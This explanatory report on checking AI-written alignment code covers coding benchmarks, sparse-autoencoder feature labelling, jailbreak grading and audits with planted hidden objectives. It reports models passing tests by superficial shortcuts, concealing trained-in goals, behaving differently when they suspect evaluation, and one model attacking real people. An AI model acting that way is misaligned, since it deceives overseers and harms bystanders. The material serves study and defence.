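The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. One check runs the AI's tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the criteria, and then writes an unusual but valid one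 to see whether it fails. Alignment researchers could test their own scorers in the same way.

One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would move.

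Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and leaves more for the model to work out. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The scores are weighted, so 45.5% is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

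Maintainers can miss problems too. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original change, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle problems in the original changes.

A script for a single ablation doesn't need to be good enough to merge, since the researcher may never open it again. That standard makes more sense for an evaluation harness that a whole team will use for a year. Thoroughness matters in both cases, though. If an agent corrects the prompt format in the training script but misses the same mistake in the harness, it creates a mismatch between training and evaluation.

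### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) notes that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. Volume is also a poor measure of progress, because a verbose solution counts for more than a short one.

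In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between writing code and directing the work, since Claude "leads" only 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they don't show which company is ahead.

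Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a larger study, examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions include which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

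Many silent errors in research code come from execution decisions, such as how to lay out a prompt or where to cut off an answer. A researcher who follows the usual division of labour may therefore never look at the lines that matter most. Knowing the subject helps. Users the classifier rated as novices at their task reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, against 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. But a session counts as a verified success if the model reading it judges that the user succeeded and finds at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. A session that produced an evaluation script with a faulty scorer could meet that standard.

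None of these figures separates alignment code from the rest. The companies' totals include a lot of other software, and the session study covers users in many occupations and leaves out automated use. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards. The figures make it likely that AI now writes much of the code for alignment experiments, at least at Anthropic, but they don't show how often that code measures what the researchers think it does.

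### Research code and the five sorting questions

A skilled person using existing libraries can probably write any of the four pieces in between an hour and a day. That is within the time horizons METR reports for the best public models.

A crash shows up in seconds and a failed reproduction within hours, but a silent error may go unnoticed until somebody gets a strange result and looks for the cause, which might be months later or never.

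Most of the checking is automated, using unit tests and comparisons with known scores. People still need to read some of the prompts and answers, or have another model read them. Reading a few dozen takes perhaps half an hour, and this step is easy to skip when all the tests pass.

No one knows how often these checks miss errors in alignment code. SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how hard such checking is, since at least 16% of its problems were still faulty after three engineers had reviewed each one. Those engineers were checking tests for ordinary software, where the right behaviour is usually clearer.

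Correct code also doesn't guarantee a meaningful result. The rule that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 takes one line to write, and a unit test can confirm that the line works. But the test can't confirm that 30 is the right cut-off, because that depends on what counts as misalignment.

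## Labeling features inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and much of their work begins with finding out what those numbers represent. A label for one feature is a short phrase such as "words about going back". A language model can write a label in seconds and a program can score it shortly afterwards, so researchers can produce many labels quickly, but they disagree about how much a good score means.

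### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token the model reads. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so a single neuron rarely has one clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of numbers) and letting the directions overlap.

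A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the model's activation, and h is a much longer list in which each entry is one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The second line rebuilds the activation from the features. The loss penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and total feature activity, with λ setting the balance. Training therefore pushes most entries of h to zero. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, but only around 50 are active on an average token.

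Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so it can find ones they did not expect. But this also means they have no list of correct features to compare its output with.

The penalty on activity can also distort the features. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig might be expected to activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. But the penalty is lower if the "pig" feature covers both and the "mammal" feature stays inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. The obvious label would be nearly right, but the exceptions would be hard to guess.

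### Writing a label and scoring it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the whole procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature is active.
2. For one feature, collect 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens.
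3. Ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common. Its short answer is the label.
4. Give the label to a language model along with other passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

Many researchers label a feature using only the passages that activate it most strongly. These labels are precise but often miss the feature's weaker activity. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths covers more, but makes some labels too vague to be useful.

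The simulation score, the older of the two main scores, is the correlation between actual and predicted activity, token by token. In this invented example, the label is "words about going back":

| | She | went | back | to | the | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.82. The prediction gets the main token right, wrongly expects some activity on "went" and misses a little on "to".

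In detection scoring, a model judges only whether a passage activates the feature at all. If five of ten passages do, and the model picks out four of those five but wrongly picks one of the others, it is right about eight of the ten and scores 0.8. Guessing would score 0.5. Fuzzing is similar, but particular tokens are marked and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

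In Paulo and colleagues' examples, a label for feminine pronouns and other words indicating a female scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A label that amounts to "nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56. The second label describes so many words that it is almost useless, but its scores are still better than guessing would produce.

### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

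Automated labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and introduced the simulation score to grade the labels. Just over 1,000 labels (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these labels more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little evidence that the neurons affected how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

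Paulo and colleagues used language models to label millions of SAE features, and found that these labels scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. They estimated that a million labels would cost $200. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person's.

Scoring costs more than labelling. With 100 passages per feature, detection with Llama costs $588 per 100,000 features. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, token-by-token simulation would cost about $219,000 per 100,000 features, compared with $5,500 for detection. A lab that wants to label every feature may therefore score only a sample.

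Some features get poor labels because the labels are based on the text that activates them rather than on their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. That effect is easy to describe, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, so its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore added an intervention score, which measures how well a label describes how the output changes when researchers alter the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this measure.

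### Good scores from a random network

If a high label score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, scores should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

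In many settings, the random networks' features scored about as well as those of the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input with new random noise every time the token appeared.

A random network still treats the same word in the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "return", and a label for it will be accurate and easy to score. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They concluded that the average label score does not capture this difference, and stated that they were not claiming SAEs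 find nothing extra in trained models.

Researchers can test SAEs more directly on artificial data, because they know which features they put in. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could recover such features almost perfectly if λ was in the right range and the SAE was large enough. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different setup in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. Recovery evidently depends heavily on how researchers build the data, and nobody knows which setup is more like a real language model.

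SAEBench compares SAEs on eight measures, including label quality, how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, and whether changing one concept leaves others unchanged. A full run takes one to two hours per SAE. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that better scores on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Larger SAEs generally had better label scores and more accurate reconstructions, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew. The exception was Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together. A team that selected SAEs by label score alone would choose the larger ones and might not notice if they were worse at keeping concepts separate.

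### Whether features help with practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the detector had not seen before. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with a task people already care about.

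The competing method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

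The features did help the team find faults in its data. The harmful and harmless examples came from different sources and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned that difference instead of harmfulness. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this kind of problem with simpler methods. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool.

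Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a classifier that handles new jailbreaks better, because a classifier built from a few understandable concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one built from many. Marks proposed a test in which a person reads the labels and removes the features that should not matter. His team had earlier used this method to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that this result was less impressive because simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

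One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on this experiment, several failed applications, and known faults such as features that fail to activate when they should. The researcher argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. Both sides agreed that SAEs can suggest hypotheses. Marks valued rough interpretability and had never needed a complete, exact list of a model's concepts, so the results changed his mind less than they might change the mind of someone who needed one.

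I think the argument about the classifier weakens the experiment as a test of whether features are real, but not as a test of whether a developer should use them to catch harmful requests.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described its wider change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks that it can test on today's models and that bear on important safety problems. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them a valuable tool.

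### Describing activity in sentences

Some of the most prominent work of 2026 doesn't use a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The description earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

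The match has its own scale, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. The models score about 0.3 or 0.4 after first learning to imitate summaries of the preceding text, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also become more useful for predicting what the model will do.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The reward does little to prevent such errors, since the wrong chronicle still points the second model towards Korean history. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more often right.

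Readers can't check a claim about what the model is "thinking" just by looking at the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. They changed things that should raise or lower this suspicion, for example by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests, and the measured suspicion generally moved in the expected direction. This supports using the measure to compare situations, but it doesn't show how often the model is actually suspicious.

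The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their models for longer. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with longer training on other models, and proposed a training method that limits the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around tasks such as catching a model's silent fabrications. Scores on every test improved early in training, but extended training could make the descriptions worse on some tests. A lab that trained for the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a less useful tool.

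Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method helped automated auditors find a hidden motive in a model. It also reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, too many for reading long transcripts in full. SAE labels take much less work to reuse, because one label applies every time the feature is active.

Feature labelling has become more experimental. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing labels, write prompts that should distinguish between them, and revise the labels based on the results. The resulting labels were better than those written in one attempt.

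### From one feature to one answer, and to a whole model

A label describes when a feature is active but not how the model uses it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find out how features combine to produce a particular answer. They replace parts of the model with sparse features that approximate those parts, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. A program removes the weakest connections, and a person groups the remaining features and works out what they do together. To test the explanation, researchers suppress or strengthen some features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as predicted.

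In 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. By the end of the first line, the model already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the last word of the second. Anthropic reported that year that understanding such a circuit took a few hours of work, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

Researchers can form the same hypothesis more quickly with the 2026 descriptions. On Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the plan affects the output, but it doesn't show most of the steps in between.

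Unlike labeling a single feature, explaining a whole model has no agreed test of success. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining their eight measures into a single score, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Even with a perfect label for every feature, we still wouldn't know how the features work together or whether the SAE had missed something important.

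### Labels and the five sorting questions

A language model takes seconds to read 40 passages of 32 tokens each and write a label for a feature. A person would need about five minutes per label, or about 40 working years for a million labels.

Scoring labels takes seconds or minutes once the SAE has been trained and the activity recorded. Training the SAE takes longer, and checking whether a new SAE design is better takes another hour or two with SAEBench.

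A language model makes the predictions, but the check compares them with recorded activity, which makes it more objective than asking a judge model whether an answer is misaligned. The scores also agree fairly well with people's judgments. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than for a scorer that looks for rare bad answers. Detection typically uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, while a real feature may be active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. A label that correctly sorts 90% of each kind scores 0.9, but on ordinary text fewer than one in a thousand of the passages it picks out would activate the feature. Smith and colleagues point out that averages can also mislead, because a few features that are hard to label may be active very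 often. If 99% of features score 0.9 and the other 1% score 0.5, the average is almost 0.9. If that 1% accounts for half of all activity, weighting features by activity lowers the average to 0.7.

A label that passes the check predicts when a feature is active. That may be enough for someone searching a dataset for odd formatting. Someone who wants to switch off a dangerous behaviour also needs to know that the feature causes it and that no other feature can produce it instead. Finding that out requires an experiment on the model itself.

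## Red-teaming and auditing models

Red-teamers test a model from the outside, by trying to make it misbehave and reading what it does. The work is a loop:

1. Choose a behaviour to look for, such as helping with a crime or hiding a mistake from the user.
2. Write requests, or build a simulated situation, that might bring the behaviour out.
3. Run the model and grade its responses.
4. Revise the inputs in light of the grades and try again.

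Some red-teamers make plain requests and see whether the model refuses. Others use jailbreaks, which may disguise a request or put it in a story. Some jailbreaks come from an automated search. An alignment audit uses the same process, but the auditor doesn't choose one behaviour to test beforehand, because they want to know whether the model has any hidden goal or bad habit.

Each round of red-teaming takes minutes, or seconds if a program runs it. A success is also quick to confirm, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the input a few times and read the responses. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the searchers may have been unlucky, unskilled or looking in the wrong place. A thousand refusals make it more likely that a model never helps with a certain crime, but they don't prove it, and a single bad response would refute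 it.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose a team draws 3,000 requests at random from everything users send, and the model handles all of them well. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The 3 in the shortcut comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, so dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for any long run without failures. At a rate of 0.1%, a model that handles a million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean trials and a grader that catches every failure.

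The limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way, and a determined attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one request in ten million gets past the safeguards, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

An attacker can also repeat a request, and the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, as it does for an agent that keeps resubmitting bad work. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without using a jailbreak. A judge model counted no successes when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, it counted at least one success for half of the requests.

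The two results are compatible. Zero failures in 50 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and if all the requests were equally hard, a rate of about 0.7% per attempt would produce the later figure. But the judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100 would produce a 63% success rate against a model that never failed. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to separate real failures from false alarms.

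### Hours of human effort

Attackers search for weaknesses, so the time a skilled person needs to break through is often more informative than a failure rate. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a set of classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. The test had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. By Anthropic's estimate, participants spent 3,700 hours on it over about five days and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a general method that works across forbidden questions. Checking a winner's entry took far less work than the search, because it meant grading only eight answers.

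The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and protection varied between companies. By then, AISI had studied more than 30 systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

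Several expert hours can't be compared directly with 3,700 public hours, because most members of the public were probably less skilled, many repeated each other's ideas, and the safeguards were different. Hours are still useful for comparing two models when the same people attack both. A short search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system is secure, since an expert who stopped after an hour would have found nothing in a system that takes several hours to break.

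### How graders err

A person can usually tell whether one response is harmful, but a search may produce hundreds of thousands, so most red-teamers rely on automatic graders. Early graders often checked for refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counted every other response, even nonsense, as a successful attack.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much this mattered. Five people rated each of 1,361 responses to harmful requests, most of them with one of 17 jailbreaks applied, and the median rating served as the right answer. The paper also introduced a rubric, StrongREJECT, for a judge model to follow:

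score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but rates 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375, whereas it would score 1 under a search for refusal phrases.

| Grader | Average error against people (scale 0 to 1) | Rank correlation with people on which jailbreaks work best |
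|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| A GPT-4 judge rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a purpose-trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search exaggerated success and also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found that one reason was that the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less competent. A researcher who picked the method with the fewest refusals could easily have picked one that produced useless answers. The better check was hardly slower, since running and grading a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of the benchmark's requests took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

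No single grader has replaced StrongREJECT. Researchers now give its rubric to newer judge models or use safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. The choice of grader still greatly affects the results. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored eight kinds of attack with several graders. Translation attacks ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when graded by a phrase search, but last, with 2.7%, when graded by a Qwen3 model using the StrongREJECT criteria. The higher figure was inflated, because 31 answers in a set of 50 from one model had only translated the request back into English.

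How often an automatic judge agrees with human raters depends largely on which answers they grade. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), people graded 97 answers and Llama Guard agreed with them on 94.8%. In all five disagreements, it counted a failure as a success. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with people on 102 of 132 answers (77%), and GPT-4o did about as well. That sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed.

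The worst result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges, including Llama Guard, with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. They could have done much better on a complete set of answers, because people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The result is still alarming for anyone who wants to use a judge to find out which flagged answers are really harmful.

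A panel of judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The errors also inflated the success rates of some attacks more than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

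*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take spoken input, gives enough detail to work through an example. Annotators graded 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge classified 454 of 500 answers correctly (90.8%). It caught 98.4% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe ones, so its labels gave a failure rate of 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from human labels. False alarms inflate the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. For a model that fails 1% of the time, a judge with these error rates would give a failure rate of 14.5%.

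That kind of bias is tolerable if the aim is an upper limit on the failure rate. A judge that misses failures makes the estimated rate too low. When UK AISI used a model to find cheating in its own evaluations, it repeatedly refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found manually. Because the monitor might still miss cases, the institute presents its totals as lower limits. Both kinds of error are easier to handle once people have graded a sample, and grading 500 answers at one a minute takes about a day.

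### Audits with a planted answer

Nobody knows how many failures an ordinary audit misses, but researchers can find out by planting failures themselves. One team trains a bad property into a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. The search may still take days, but comparing a guess with the planted answer takes minutes.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever reward models (which score answers during training) tend to overrate, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. Because only one team lacked that access, we can't tell how much of the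 difference came from access and how much from the team itself, but being able to search the training data for suspicious themes is plainly a big advantage.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the work to three AI agents, described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. One does open-ended red-teaming and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another builds tests for a behaviour a researcher names, and 88% of its tests measured what they should. The third, an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, solved the hidden-objective game only 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include a right answer about 75% of the time, but an auditor without the answer key would still have to recognise it.

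Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained all the models not to confess. An agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. At three days per audit, people would need over 95 years to do these one after another.

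The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tools raised this to over 50% by having another model write many varied prompts and returning all the answers together. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every reply. Another model was harder to audit because it gave unusually positive feedback only to people who said they worked at Anthropic, so an auditor who never mentioned the company would see nothing odd.

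Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Some tools reliably revealed the planted behaviour when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, yet agents with those tools did no better. The agents used a tool only a few times, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk. The scoring was also lenient, because an agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be correct, while in a real audit someone would have to investigate every guess.

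Planting hidden behaviours lets researchers measure how often an audit finds them, which makes a clean result easier to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds half of such behaviours without raising false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance modestly, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. This estimate holds only if accidental behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. There is no strong reason to assume they are, because in Sheshadri and colleagues' models the training method alone made a large difference to how easy behaviours were to find.

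Auditing tests should include some harmless models to measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the sample was very small. Three detections out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and with only two benign models, the false-alarm rate is almost unknown. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide their behavior, which made them easier to catch than models that do hide it.

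### Petri

Most audits have no planted answer, and setting them up by hand is slow. Someone has to build a believable setting, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool from October 2025, automates much of this:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. These descriptions are called seed instructions.
2. An auditor model plays the scenario out with the model under test. It acts as the user, invents the results of any tools, and adapts when the model does something unexpected.
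3. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the scenarios.

For Petri's first release, the team ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. A researcher can therefore test a hunch by writing a paragraph, where the same test once took days of programming. When Anthropic gave the project away, it reported that it had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The new owner is Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

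Petri's results still depend on the scenarios people write. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent Petri as one of its tools, but they note that most of the standard scenarios offer opportunities for sabotage and so are poorly suited to testing for behaviours like flattery. Scores are most useful for comparing models on the same scenarios with the same judge, and become harder to trust once a developer uses them as a training target.

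### Models that suspect a test

Every method described so far relies on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. That assumption is becoming less safe because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

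A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used evidence from inside the model to judge whether test-awareness had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

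Experiments disagree on the direction of the effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it, which would mean that tests make models look safer than they are. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found instead that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

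A small experiment on a newer model fits that last finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, which the model took 34% of the time. Adding one sentence that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hints at the purpose of the test, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen suggest. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single, rather obvious trap.

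A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 trials without a failure, and always behaved well when it did, only the other 120 trials would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use would then rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%. That is close to a worst case, but a team that doesn't know how suspicion changes the model's behaviour can't rule it out.

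A failure in a test remains informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Suspicion of a test makes the asymmetry worse because it weakens the evidence from clean results more than the evidence from failures.

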